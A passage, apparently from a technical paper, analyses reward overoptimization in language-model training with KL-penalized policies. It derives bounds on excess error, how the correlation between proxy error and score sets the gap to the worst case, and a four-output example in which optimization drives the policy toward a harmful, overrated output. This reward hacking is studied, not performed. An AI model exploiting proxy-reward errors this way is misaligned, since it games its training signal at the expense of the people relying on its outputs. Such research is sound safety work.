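Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, prove that if a policy within the budget has an expected error within ε of the limit, its KL divergence from the last tilt is at most λε. In the example, a policy with an excess error of nearly 1.163 therefore has almost the same distribution as the last tilt, whose excess error is 0.646. Nearly all of the difference in error comes from errors above 1,000, which the first policy makes about once in 4,000 outputs.

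This example contradicts the second part of Gourgoulias and colleagues' theorem. The error's moment-generating function is finite around zero, as they assume, and its threshold is finite, at 0.483 nats. They conclude that such an error must have an upper limit, but this one has none. Their proof wrongly assumes that Λ(λ) and its slope go to infinity whenever the range of possible λ ends at a finite value. Here the range ends at λ = 1, where both are finite. The second part would hold if it also required the slope to go to infinity at a finite endpoint. The first part still holds, and the inequality is still the lowest possible limit on excess error at every budget.

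### Why heavy tails still matter when outputs are finite in number

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length can produce only finitely many outputs, so Λ(λ) is the logarithm of a finite sum and is finite for every λ. For any budget below −ln p, where p is the probability under π₀ of the outputs with the largest error, the worst-case policy is a tilt of π₀. At or above −ln p, it is π₀ restricted to those outputs. A worst-case policy therefore always exists, and its expected error is finite.

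Strictly speaking, then, such a model cannot have heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call an error "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

The error with tail t⁻³ shows why the looser definition is useful. Discarding every output whose error exceeds a million removes a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸, and all the tilts then exist. Yet the policy with a divergence of 0.0024 nats still has an excess error of 14.9, compared with 15 before, and the worst-case policy at that budget has at least as much. Lam's expansion now applies in principle because the error has an upper limit, but it gives an excess error of only about 0.1 at this budget. It becomes accurate only at far smaller budgets.

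Truncating the reference model is also a known remedy in finance, but Kruse and colleagues object that the cutoff is always somewhat arbitrary. For a language model, the set of possible outputs fixes the largest error. Someone choosing a KL budget is unlikely to know how large that error is, because ordinary samples from π₀ will almost never include the output that produces it.

For a finite model, the expected error a policy can reach within a KL budget depends on how large an output's error is relative to the logarithm of its improbability. Raising one output from a minute probability p to a small probability q adds about q times its error to the expected error and uses about q ln(q/p) nats. If an output has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under π₀, producing it once in a thousand responses uses 0.99 nats. This adds one unit of expected error if the output's error is 1,000, about the same rate as in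 the far tail of exponential error, and a thousand units if its error is a million.

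## When is the optimum of the proxy itself the worst case?

The proxy optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(θr̂), and the worst-case policy multiplies it by exp(λe). After normalization, the two policies agree exactly when θr̂ − λe has the same value for every output that π₀ can produce. With a = θ/λ, this means

e(y) = a·r̂(y) + b

where a is above zero and b is any constant. In other words, the error must be a rising straight-line function of the score. Outputs that π₀ never produces don't matter, because neither tilt can produce them.

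This condition does not depend on the budget. If it holds, the proxy optimum at any strength θ is the error tilt of strength θ/a, so lowering β moves the policy from one worst case to another. If it fails, the proxy optimum is not an error tilt at any positive strength, although the two can still approach the same limit. In the four-output example, both approach the policy that always produces D.

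The example fails the condition because B and C have the same score but different errors, so error can't be a straight-line function of score. Real proxies always have some scatter of this kind. Examples with only two outputs can't show this problem when the scores differ, because a line passes through any two points. The proxy optimum can therefore differ from the worst case only when there are three or more outputs, or when error does not rise with the score.

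### What a straight-line error does to the true reward

Since r = r̂ − e, the condition also fixes the true reward:

r = (1 − a)r̂ − b

If a is between 0 and 1, the true reward rises with the score, so the proxy ranks every output correctly, although it overrates the best outputs most. The proxy optimum is then also a tilt in the true reward, with strength θ/(1 − a). It therefore has both the largest expected error and the largest expected true reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. For example, if r̂ = 2r, the error is half the score, so a = 1/2.

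If a = 1, the true reward is constant and every gain in score is error. If a > 1, the true reward falls as the score rises. For example, a proxy with its sign reversed, r̂ = −r, has a = 2. Gourgoulias and colleagues prove that a tilt of negative strength gives the lowest mean at a given KL divergence, just as a positive one gives the highest. When a > 1, the proxy optimum is a negative tilt in the true reward, so it is the worst policy at that KL divergence for true reward as well as for error.

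If a is negative, the condition fails because error falls as the score rises. By the same theorem, the proxy optimum then has the lowest expected error of any policy with the same KL divergence. For example, a = −1 when r̂ = r/2.

To compare these cases, suppose the score is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under π₀. The proxy optimum at 2 nats then raises the expected score by 2, of which 2a is error and 2(1 − a) is true reward.

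| a | Example | Change in error | Change in true reward | Share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | r̂ = r/2 | −2 | +4 | −1 |
| 0 | r̂ = r | 0 | +2 | undefined |
| 1/2 | r̂ = 2r | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | r constant | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | r̂ = −r | +4 | −2 | 1 |

In the last three rows, the proxy optimum attains the bound on error, but the true reward rises in one, stays the same in another and falls in the third.

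### Error depends on the proxy's units

The rows for r/2, r and 2r describe the same proxy in different units. In general, suppose we multiply every score by a positive number c and also multiply β by c. The exponent r̂/β does not change, so neither does the policy. Rescaling the proxy therefore leaves the family of reachable policies as it was, along with the KL divergence and true reward of each one. (If we rescale the scores but leave β alone, the policy moves along the family. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.)

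The error, however, becomes c·r̂ − r. This changes Λ, and with it the bound and the worst-case policy.

In the four-output example, the proxy optimum at 0.144 nats has θ ≈ 0.99 and produces A 35% of the time, B 47%, C 14% and D 4%. It raises the expected true reward from 0.29 to 0.43. The table keeps this policy fixed and changes only the units of the score.

| Scores multiplied by | Errors of A, B, C, D | Excess error of the proxy optimum | Worst-case excess error | Share of the worst case |
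|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0, −0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.005 | 0.233 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.148 | 0.299 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0.433 | 0.516 | 0.84 |

As c grows, the score dominates the true reward in the error c·r̂ − r, and the share approaches 1 for any proxy whose scores vary. As c shrinks toward zero, the error approaches −r, so the worst-case policy becomes the one that lowers the true reward most, and the share in the example falls to about −0.58. A share of the worst case therefore means little unless the proxy and the true reward have a common scale. They do in the example, because a good answer is worth 1 in both.

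When the error is a linear function of the score, however, changing the units can't move a across 1. Multiplying the scores by a positive factor c replaces 1 − a with (1 − a)/c, which can change the sign of a but not of 1 − a. For example, halving the scores of the proxy r̂ = 2r removes its error. But if r̂ = −r, no positive factor makes the proxy's optimum raise the true reward.

### Which error would make a given policy the worst case?

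We can also start from a policy and look for the error that would make it the worst case. By the slack identity, a policy π attains the bound only if it is a tilt in the error, so the error must be proportional to ln(π/π₀), apart from a constant. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, make the same observation for any two distributions whose KL divergences from each other are both finite. For any ν above zero, the function ν ln(π/π₀) makes the bound exact, and its mean under π is ν KL(π‖π₀). Its mean under π₀ is −ν KL(π₀‖π), so the excess error is

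ν( KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π) )

Every policy that meets their condition, apart from π₀ itself, is therefore the worst case for some error. One example is the earlier policy that produces D ten times as often as π₀. Its log ratio has one value on D and a single lower value on A, B and C. It fell short of the worst case at 0.144 nats only because the proxy also scored C incorrectly.

For the proxy optimum, ln(π_β/π₀) equals θr̂ − ln Z, so the error that makes this policy the worst case is the proxy score, up to scale and a constant. This is the straight-line condition again. We cannot tell from the policy's probabilities alone whether it is the worst case for the proxy's actual error.

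### The proxy optimum attains the bound on its own score

The change-of-measure bound holds for any function, so we can apply it to the score instead of the error. Mroueh does this and shows that the proxy optimum meets the resulting limit exactly:

gain in expected score = ( KL(π_β‖π₀) + Λ_r̂(θ) ) / θ

where Λ_r̂ is the log moment-generating function of the centred score. In the example this gives 0.285 at 0.144 nats.

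Mroueh also derives a simpler Gaussian ceiling, σ√(2K), for scores whose Λ_r̂ never exceeds that of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. This ceiling grows with the square root of K, as proxy scores had in earlier experiments. A better training algorithm cannot exceed it, but the ceiling can be higher for a reference policy whose scores have a heavier upper tail.

A policy can attain the limit on the score without attaining the limit on either of its parts. In the example, the proxy optimum's gain of 0.285 consists of 0.137 in true reward and 0.148 in error. At that KL divergence, any policy could gain at most 0.266 in true reward or 0.299 in error, so the proxy optimum reaches about half of each limit.

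Mroueh goes on to bound the true reward of the proxy optimum by subtracting a term for overestimation from the gain in score. In the notation used here, the resulting limit simplifies to

( KL(π_β‖π₀) + Λ_r(θ) ) / θ

where Λ_r is the same function for the true reward. This is just the change-of-measure bound for the true reward, and it holds for every policy with the same KL divergence. In the example it gives 0.266, nearly twice what the proxy optimum gains. The subtracted term is small because it averages the overestimation under a policy optimized for the true reward, which rarely produces D.

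This limit cannot explain why true reward eventually falls during optimization, although Mroueh offers it as an explanation. The limit is never below the best gain any policy could achieve within the budget, and that gain does not shrink as the budget grows.

### The KL penalty as a defense against an adversary

Some researchers have asked which errors the KL penalty protects against. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows that maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The player chooses a policy, and the adversary then subtracts an amount from the reward of each output but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount.

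Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the adversary's penalty into a constraint. The adversary may subtract any function Δ(y) from the reward as long as

E_π₀[ exp(θΔ) ] ≤ 1

Under this constraint, the Donsker–Varadhan formula implies that E_π[Δ] is at most β KL(π‖π₀), with equality when Δ = β ln(π/π₀). The training objective, E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π₀), is therefore the lowest expected reward the adversary can force on the policy. If the proxy's real error satisfies the constraint, the expected true reward is at least as high as the objective.

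Under the constraint, the adversary cannot lower some rewards without raising others, but it can lower the reward of a rare output a lot while raising the others only slightly. At θ ≈ 0.99 in the example, it can lower D's reward by 3 points if it raises the reward of each other output by 0.21.

The adversary's best choice against the proxy optimum is Δ = r̂ − β ln Z, which leaves every output with the same reward, β ln Z. Ortega and Lee call this indifference, because the player has no reason to prefer one output to another. This is also the case a = 1, where the true reward is constant.

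The proxy's actual error may not be one the adversary could choose. In the example, the average of exp(θe) under π₀ is 1.34, which violates the constraint. Subtracting 0.295 from every error would satisfy it, so we can still guarantee a true reward of 0.255, which is the objective of 0.550 minus the same 0.295. This guarantee is below the policy's actual true reward of 0.43, and even below the 0.29 that π₀ achieves without any training. Weakening the penalty raises θ, which gives large errors more weight in the average and shrinks the set of allowed errors further.

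What the adversary may change also depends on the form of the penalty. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) shows that reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, solves a game against an adversary who chooses the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) describes the set of rewards from which this adversary chooses after seeing the policy. Its constraint on the rewards contains no reference policy, and the worst-case reward is r̂ − ln π. With a finite number of actions, ln π is never positive, so the adversary never lowers a reward.

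In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, two actions have rewards 2 and 1. The entropy-regularized optimum chooses the first action 73% of the time, and the worst-case reward is 2.31 for both. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the adversary now sets both rewards to 1.62, lowering the first and raising the second. They argue that this second version describes robustness better, since a useful guarantee should cover rewards that turn out lower than expected. It also avoids the conclusion, which they attribute to the 2021 paper, that stronger regularization can make a policy less robust.

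Eysenbach and Levine also tested their result on four simulated control tasks. Only the entropy-regularized method did well under the worst-case reward. But that reward is r̂ − ln π, and this method maximizes its expected value, so the test gives little evidence about robustness to other errors in the reward.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lets an adversary change the vector of proxy scores by a fixed total amount, with no discount for outputs that are rare under π₀. The adversary aims to maximize regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best policy. In the version that the paper's algorithm uses, it therefore adds the whole amount to a single response that scores high but that the policy seldom produces. The KL adversary instead subtracts most from the outputs whose probability training has multiplied most.

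## How does the correlation between error and proxy score set the gap at small budgets?

The errors of real proxies vary among outputs with the same score, so the proxy optimum usually has less excess error than the worst case. At small KL budgets, the correlation between error and score under π₀ determines the size of this gap. If the correlation is 0.3, a policy slightly optimized for the proxy has about 30% of the maximum excess error possible at its KL divergence.

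### Optimization leaves the average error at each score alone

Because it tilts by score alone, the proxy optimum changes how often each score occurs but not the conditional mean error g(s).

In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) prove the same property for rewards that combine several scores. Their method, MARTINI, learns to combine scores that are easy to evaluate into one reward, then uses it to steer a generative model toward outputs that would score highly on a reward that is harder to evaluate.

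The expected true reward of best-of-n sampling also depends on the error only through g. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this reward as a weighted average of G(s) = E₀[r | r̂ = s], the mean true reward of outputs with score s. Error is score minus true reward, so g(s) = s − G(s).

A short identity turns this into a formula for excess error. Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which a policy changes the probability of output y. The average of w under π₀ is 1, so

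E_π[e] − E_π₀[e] = E₀[ew] − E₀[e]E₀[w] = Cov₀(e, w)

Cov₀ is the covariance under π₀, which is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. The identity holds for any policy that produces only outputs π₀ can produce, as long as the averages are finite. For the proxy optimum, w depends only on the score, so we can replace e with g(r̂) without changing the result.

Sargood and colleagues state the identity for the true reward and note that Monteiro Paes and colleagues published it concurrently. The algebra is elementary, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues put it to practical use. Developers can estimate every term on the right-hand side from samples of the reference policy, so they can predict what optimal training would achieve before they train.

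In their experiments on summarization and safety, the predicted gain in score typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though it took more when β was small. One term in the printed estimator swaps the reward being optimized with the reward being measured. This makes no difference in their experiments, where the two are the same, but it needs correcting before the estimator is used to predict true reward or error.

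### Why the share tends to the correlation

As θ = 1/β rises, the logarithm of each output's probability changes at a rate equal to its score minus the current average score. It follows that

dE[e]/dθ = Cov(e, r̂)  and  dK/dθ = θ Var(r̂)

with both right-hand sides computed under the current policy. The second equation is the earlier one for error tilts, with the score in place of the error.

When θ is small, the current policy is almost π₀. Write σ_e and σ_r̂ for the standard deviations of error and score under π₀, and γ for their correlation, which is Cov₀(e, r̂)/(σ_e σ_r̂). Then the excess error is about θγσ_eσ_r̂ and the KL divergence is about θ²σ_r̂²/2. Eliminating θ gives

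excess error of the proxy optimum ≈ γσ_e√(2K)

By Lam's expansion, the worst case at the same KL budget K is about σ_e√(2K). The share of the worst case that proxy optimization reaches therefore tends to γ as K goes to zero.

The same argument applies to any small change to the policy. If w = 1 + h with h small, the KL divergence is about half the variance of h, and the excess error is Cov₀(e, h). The share is then close to the correlation between e and h. When a training run misses the proxy optimum, we can therefore estimate its share from the changes it made to the probabilities.

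This limit requires light-tailed error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the worst case is infinite at every budget, so any policy with finite excess error has a share of zero, regardless of the correlation.

In the four-output example, Cov₀(e, r̂) = 0.101, σ_e = 0.407 and σ_r̂ = 0.512, so γ = 0.48. The exact shares at three budgets are close to γ.

| KL budget (nats) | Excess error of the proxy optimum | Worst-case excess error | Share |
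|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.47 |
| 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.160 | 0.48 |
| 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.299 | 0.49 |

The share barely changes, but error makes up a growing part of the score gain, from 38% of the first tiny gain to 52% of the total gain at 0.144 nats. Over the same range, the worst-case policy also gains error faster than its variance predicts, because both policies make D much more common.

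Carrying the expansions one step further shows how quickly the share leaves γ in general:

share ≈ γ + √(K/2) × ( M − (2/3)γS_r̂ − (1/3)γS_e )

S_r̂ and S_e are the skewnesses of the score and the error (their average cubed deviations, in units of standard deviation). M is the average of the error's deviation times the square of the score's deviation, in the same units. In the example, M is 0.71 and the two subtracted terms add up to 0.91, so M and the subtracted terms nearly cancel. When they don't cancel, the proxy's share moves away from γ faster.

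We can also split γ into two factors, which correspond to two ways of failing the straight-line condition:

γ = corr₀( g(r̂), r̂ ) × √( Var₀(g(r̂)) / Var₀(e) )

The first factor falls below 1 if the average error is not an increasing linear function of the score. In the example it is 0.63, because g rises by 0.23 between scores 0 and 1 but by 2.77 between scores 1 and 2. The second factor falls below 1 if outputs with the same score have different errors, as B and C do in the example, where this factor is 0.76.

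To estimate γ well, a sample must include the outputs that contribute much of the covariance. D contributes nearly half of it but has a probability of only 0.01. More than a third of samples of 100 outputs would contain no D, and the correlation among the other three kinds of output is 0.39.

### Gaussian error and score

If error and score are jointly Gaussian under π₀, tilting in the score produces a share γ of the worst-case excess error at every budget. The tilt raises the mean error by exactly θCov₀(e, r̂), and its KL divergence is θ²σ_r̂²/2. Setting that divergence equal to K gives an excess error of γσ_e√(2K), compared with σ_e√(2K) in the worst case.

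The earlier formula for the share, 1 − KL(π_β‖π_λ)/(λΔ(π_λ)), also gives γ. For two tilts of a joint Gaussian, KL(π_β‖π_λ) is half the variance of θr̂ − λe. At equal budgets, θσ_r̂ and λσ_e both equal √(2K), so the KL is 2K(1 − γ). The denominator is λ²σ_e² = 2K, so the share is 1 − (1 − γ) = γ.

Sargood and colleagues prove a small-θ version of this divergence formula for bounded rewards with any distribution. They rescale two rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then tilt by each with strength θ. The KL divergence between the two tilts is θ² times one minus the correlation between the rewards, plus terms of order θ³. When the two rewards are error and proxy score, the limit is again γ.

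People usually report how well a proxy correlates with the true reward, not with its own error. If both rewards are standardized and have correlation ρ, the error has variance 2(1 − ρ) and its covariance with the score is 1 − ρ. So

γ = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )

The table shows what this means for Gaussian rewards at 2 nats, where the proxy optimum raises the expected score by two standard deviations.

| Correlation ρ of proxy and true reward | Change in true reward | Change in error | Worst-case excess error | Share |
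|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.8 | +0.2 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | +2 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| −1 | −2 | +4 | 4.00 | 1 |

Optimizing a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward achieves 90% of the largest gain in true reward possible at that KL divergence, and 22% of the largest possible error. Because of the square root, the error share falls slowly as the proxy improves, and reducing it to 10% requires a correlation of 0.98.

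A proxy unrelated to the true reward has a share of 0.71 rather than 1 because half the variance of its error, r̂ − r, comes from the true reward. The worst-case policy increases the error partly by choosing outputs with low true reward, whereas the proxy optimum leaves the true reward unchanged.

### Independent noise and calibrated proxies

Two proxies whose errors have the same distribution have the same worst case, but optimizing them can reach very different shares of it. The share depends on whether the error is independent of the true reward or has the same mean at every proxy score.

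Suppose first that the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. Then Cov₀(e, r̂) equals the variance of the noise, and

γ = σ_e/σ_r̂

An exact result also holds for any distributions whose tilts exist. The factor exp(θr̂) splits into exp(θr) × exp(θe), so the proxy optimum tilts the true reward and the error separately, each with strength θ. Its KL divergence is the sum of the divergences that the two tilts produce. The proxy optimum therefore has the same excess error as a worst-case policy whose budget equals the divergence from the error tilt alone.

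In the Gaussian case, the error accounts for a fraction σ_e²/σ_r̂² of the KL divergence, and the share is the square root of that fraction. When the error is noise with half the standard deviation of the true reward, the fraction is 20% and the share is 0.45.

Gui and colleagues show how the expected true reward changes with the score when the noise is Gaussian and the true reward is bounded. The slope of G at score s is the variance of the true reward among outputs with that score, divided by the noise variance. The conditional mean error therefore has slope

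g′(s) = 1 − Var₀(r | r̂ = s)/σ_e²

Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise has standard deviation 0.4. At a score of 0.5, the slope of g is about −0.56, because a higher score is strong evidence of a good output. Well above 1, the slope approaches 1, because nearly all outputs there are already good and any extra score is error. Even independent noise can therefore make the conditional mean error far from linear in the score.

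Now suppose instead that the proxy is calibrated, meaning that outputs with score s have an average true reward of exactly s, for every s. The mean error is then zero at every score, so the proxy optimum has no excess error at any budget, and its average true reward rises by as much as its average score. A proxy is calibrated when it is the conditional expectation of the true reward given the information available to the reward model.

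A calibrated proxy can still make large errors on individual outputs. If the available information explains half of the variance in the true reward, the other half is error. The change-of-measure bound then allows substantial excess error. The worst-case policy attains this bound, but optimizing the proxy produces no excess error.

We can calibrate the proxy in the four-output example by replacing each score with the average true reward of the outputs that have it. A scores 0, B and C score 0.77, and D scores −1. B is now underrated by 0.23 and C overrated by 0.77. At 0.144 nats, the worst-case policy for these errors has an excess error of 0.16, while the proxy optimum has none. The proxy optimum raises true reward by 0.21, compared with 0.14 under the original scores. Most of the improvement comes from giving D a low score, which requires knowing that this one output in a hundred is harmful.

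Calibration does not always improve the policy. If proxy and true reward are jointly Gaussian, calibrating the proxy only changes its mean and its units. Give the true reward a standard deviation of 1, and let the proxy have correlation ρ with it and standard deviation c. Then

γ = (c − ρ) / √(c² − 2cρ + 1)

Apart from a constant, the proxy is calibrated when c = ρ and equals the true reward plus independent noise when c = 1/ρ.

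| Correlation ρ | Share if calibrated | Share if standardized | Share with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The three proxies in each row differ only by a change of units, so they lead to the same policies and the same true reward at each KL divergence. A share of zero in the first column therefore means that the score gain matches the gain in true reward, but the policy is no better than the others in its row.

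### What prediction error controls

Reward models are usually judged by how well they predict, and the main theorem of Sargood and colleagues connects prediction to optimization. It compares the policy tilted in the true reward with the policy tilted in the proxy, at the same small strength θ. For bounded rewards and a fixed proxy with the same mean as the true reward under π₀,

KL( tilt in r ‖ tilt in r̂ ) = (θ²/2) E₀[e²] + terms of order θ³

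So at small strengths, lowering the mean squared error brings the proxy optimum closer to the ideal policy. The theorem also splits the mean squared error in two. Write μ for the conditional expectation of the true reward given the proxy's inputs. Then

E₀[e²] = E₀[(r − μ)²] + E₀[(r̂ − μ)²]

The first term is variation that no function of those inputs can predict. Better fitting can only reduce the second.

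However, two proxies with the same mean squared error can have different excess errors. Suppose the true reward is Gaussian with variance 1 and both proxies have a mean squared error of 0.25. If one proxy adds independent Gaussian noise to the true reward, its optimum has an excess error of 0.25θ. If the other is calibrated, its optimum has no excess error.

At equal KL divergence, the noisy proxy still raises true reward slightly more than the calibrated one, because it correlates more strongly with true reward. It achieves 89% of the largest possible gain, compared with 87% for the calibrated proxy.

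Sargood and colleagues also show that optimization at a small enough strength raises true reward if the proxy predicts true reward better than a constant would. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The derivative of expected true reward with respect to θ is Cov(r, r̂), so true reward rises at first whenever it is positively correlated with the proxy under π₀, or equivalently whenever Cov₀(e, r̂) < Var₀(r̂).

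Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare the two tilts at equal strength. At small θ, the true reward lost by using a proxy is approximately −θCov₀(r, e), which is linear in θ, and at any θ the loss cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest true reward. They overstate their result when they describe the loss as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. The exponential appears in their exact formula and in a constant in their upper bound, but the loss itself need not grow that way.

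### Which kind of error does a learned reward model have?

A reward model trained on unlimited data would be a calibrated proxy if it fit numerical rewards by least squares and could represent any function of its inputs. It would converge to the conditional expectation μ, because μ is the function that minimizes mean squared error.

With finite data, the fitted model is r̂ = μ + ξ, where ξ is estimation error that depends on which examples were in the training set. Suppose that ξ is uncorrelated with μ under π₀. The unpredictable part of the true reward, r − μ, is uncorrelated with anything the model can compute from its inputs. That leaves

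Cov₀(e, r̂) = Var₀(ξ)

This is the same formula as for independent noise, with ξ in place of the whole error. A higher ξ raises both an output's score and its error, so optimizing the score favors outputs that the model happens to overrate. The unpredictable part of the true reward adds to the worst case but not to the excess error of the proxy optimum.

For example, suppose the true reward has variance 1 and a model can predict 70% of that variance from its inputs. If estimation error has variance 0.4, then γ is 0.46. Four times as much data would typically reduce the variance of the estimation error to about 0.1, and γ to 0.18.

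Regularization, which penalizes extreme predictions, has the opposite effect because it shrinks the scores. In the first case, with a variance of 0.4, multiplying every score by 0.64 would bring γ to zero, and stronger shrinkage would make it negative. But shrinking all scores by the same factor only changes their units, so the correlation with the true reward stays at 0.67. A model without estimation error would reach 0.84, the square root of the predictable fraction of the variance. Sargood and colleagues prove that no function of the inputs can have a higher correlation.

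One of their experiments is consistent with estimation error making the tilt worse. To steer an image generator, they fitted weights for four existing reward models using 32 scored images per prompt. Over seven prompts, the average KL divergence between the ideal tilt and the tilt in the fitted combination was 0.466 nats. Giving the four models equal weight produced a slightly smaller divergence, 0.436 nats. The experiment does not isolate the cause, and the fitted weights did better on measures of how closely the steered images matched the ideal distribution.

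Developers usually train reward models on comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Sargood and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to such comparisons may not recover the conditional expectation, even with unlimited data.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model can distinguish only two kinds of output. The first always has a true reward of 0, and the second has a true reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. People prefer the second kind 98% of the time when its reward is 4 and 50% when it is 0, for an average of 74%. The fitted difference in score is therefore 1.05, while the average difference in true reward is 2. The error falls as the score rises, so γ is negative.

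Finite comparison data can have the opposite effect. If a model orders every pair in its training data correctly, multiplying all its scores by any factor above 1 lowers the training loss. Training therefore keeps increasing the scale of the scores unless regularization or early stopping prevents it, and γ approaches 1 as that scale grows.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that the difference between proxy and true reward can grow without bound even when the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum. Some of that difference may be harmless, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the loss nor the excess error.

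The training method alone therefore does not determine γ. Developers can measure it by collecting true rewards for a sample of reference outputs. They can also reduce the contribution from estimation error by averaging n independently trained reward models, which divides the variance of ξ by n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward from optimizing the average of n models converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to the true reward from optimizing the models' expected score. Any error the models share remains in that expected score. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which averaging reduced overoptimization without eliminating it, which suggests that learned reward models have both independent and shared errors.

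Measuring prediction error under π₀ makes most sense when θ is small and the optimized policy still resembles π₀. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study what happens when the policy moves away from π₀. In their model, the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in a high-dimensional Gaussian input, and a two-layer network learns the reward from noisy labels. They stress that a small error under π₀ alone does not guarantee a good policy, because exponential weighting can amplify mild errors where the reward is large.

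The proposed remedy gives high-reward examples more weight in the final stage of fitting. Ideally, the weight is exponential in the observed label. In practice, an earlier proxy may have to supply the weights, and that proxy's errors narrow the range of β for which the guarantee holds.

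## Why can correlation under the reference mislead at large budgets?

The correlation γ is measured over outputs sampled from π₀. As the KL penalty weakens, the proxy optimum draws more of its outputs from the top of the score range, so its error depends increasingly on how error relates to score in that range. Outputs too rare under π₀ to affect γ much can then determine how much error the policy has and whether it is any good.

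### The four outputs again

In the four-output example γ is 0.48, and at 0.144 nats the share of the worst case was still 0.49. Larger budgets look different.

| KL divergence (nats) | Probability of D | Share of the worst case | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 2.31 | 0.58 | 0.90 | −0.26 |
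| 4.61 (limit) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

True reward peaks at 0.45, near 0.31 nats, and drops below its starting value at about 0.98 nats. The share climbs because each optimization step depends on the covariance between error and score under the current policy, not under π₀. At 0.58 nats, D makes up 14% of outputs, and the correlation under that policy is 0.76.

Suppose D's true reward is −2 instead of −1, and the proxy scores it 1, the same as B and C. D's error is still 3, so the distribution of error does not change, and neither do the worst-case policy and the change-of-measure bound. The correlation falls only modestly, to 0.36.

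| KL divergence (nats) | Share of the worst case | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 0.92 (limit) | 0.18 | 0.70 |

D is now more harmful, yet optimization does much better. The proxy optimum can only move probability from A to the other three outputs together, and three quarters of that probability goes to B. Once A has no probability left, the policy stops changing. At the same 0.92 nats, optimizing the original proxy reaches 70% of the worst case and lowers true reward to 0.31.

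The two limits follow from one formula. With finitely many outputs, the proxy optimum approaches π₀ restricted to the outputs with the highest score. If those have total probability p under π₀, the KL divergence approaches −ln p and the excess error approaches

g(s_max) − E₀[e]

where s_max is the highest score. The mean error at the top score is 3 in the first version and 0.3 in the second. No other value of g appears, so the correlation under π₀ has no direct bearing on where optimization ends up. What counts is whether the large errors sit at the very top of the score ranking or are mixed in with good outputs.

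Making the exploit rarer delays the damage only modestly. Suppose D, as originally defined, has probability one in a million, and A's probability increases to make up the difference. The correlation is then 0.39, and a sample of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly contain no D. True reward rises to 0.76 at 0.93 nats, which looks like a success. But the policy produces D 10% of the time by 1.9 nats and half the time by 6.7 nats, when true reward is below zero.

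### Independent error: two tilts share one budget

When error and true reward are independent under π₀, the KL divergence of the proxy optimum is K_e + K_r. K_e comes from the worst-case tilt toward error, and K_r comes from a tilt toward higher true reward. Both tilts have strength θ.

How the budget divides depends on θ. Each part grows at a rate of θ times the variance of that component under its own tilt:

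dK_e/dθ = θ Var_θ(e)  and  dK_r/dθ = θ Var_θ(r)

For two Gaussians, these variances don't change under tilting, so the share stayed at γ. A bounded component concentrates near its limit as the tilt grows, and its variance shrinks to zero. If a component has an exponential tail, its tilted variance grows without bound and it uses nearly all of the KL budget.

A high share doesn't necessarily mean that true reward is low. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4. The share starts at 0.62. Raising the true reward to 1 takes only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so at 8 nats, 7.3 have gone to the error and the share is 0.96. True reward by then exceeds 0.999. The policy is close to the worst case for error because true reward is already near its maximum, and optimizing the proxy further raises almost nothing but the error.

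Independence between error and true reward also rules out the rise and fall of true reward in the four-output example. Under independence, the expected true reward at the proxy optimum is the mean of r under a tilt in r alone, which never decreases as θ grows. So if true reward falls while training stays on the path of proxy optima, error and true reward must be dependent. Kwa and colleagues suspect such dependence in earlier experiments where optimizing a reward model eventually lowered the gold score, because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

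### How light must the tail be?

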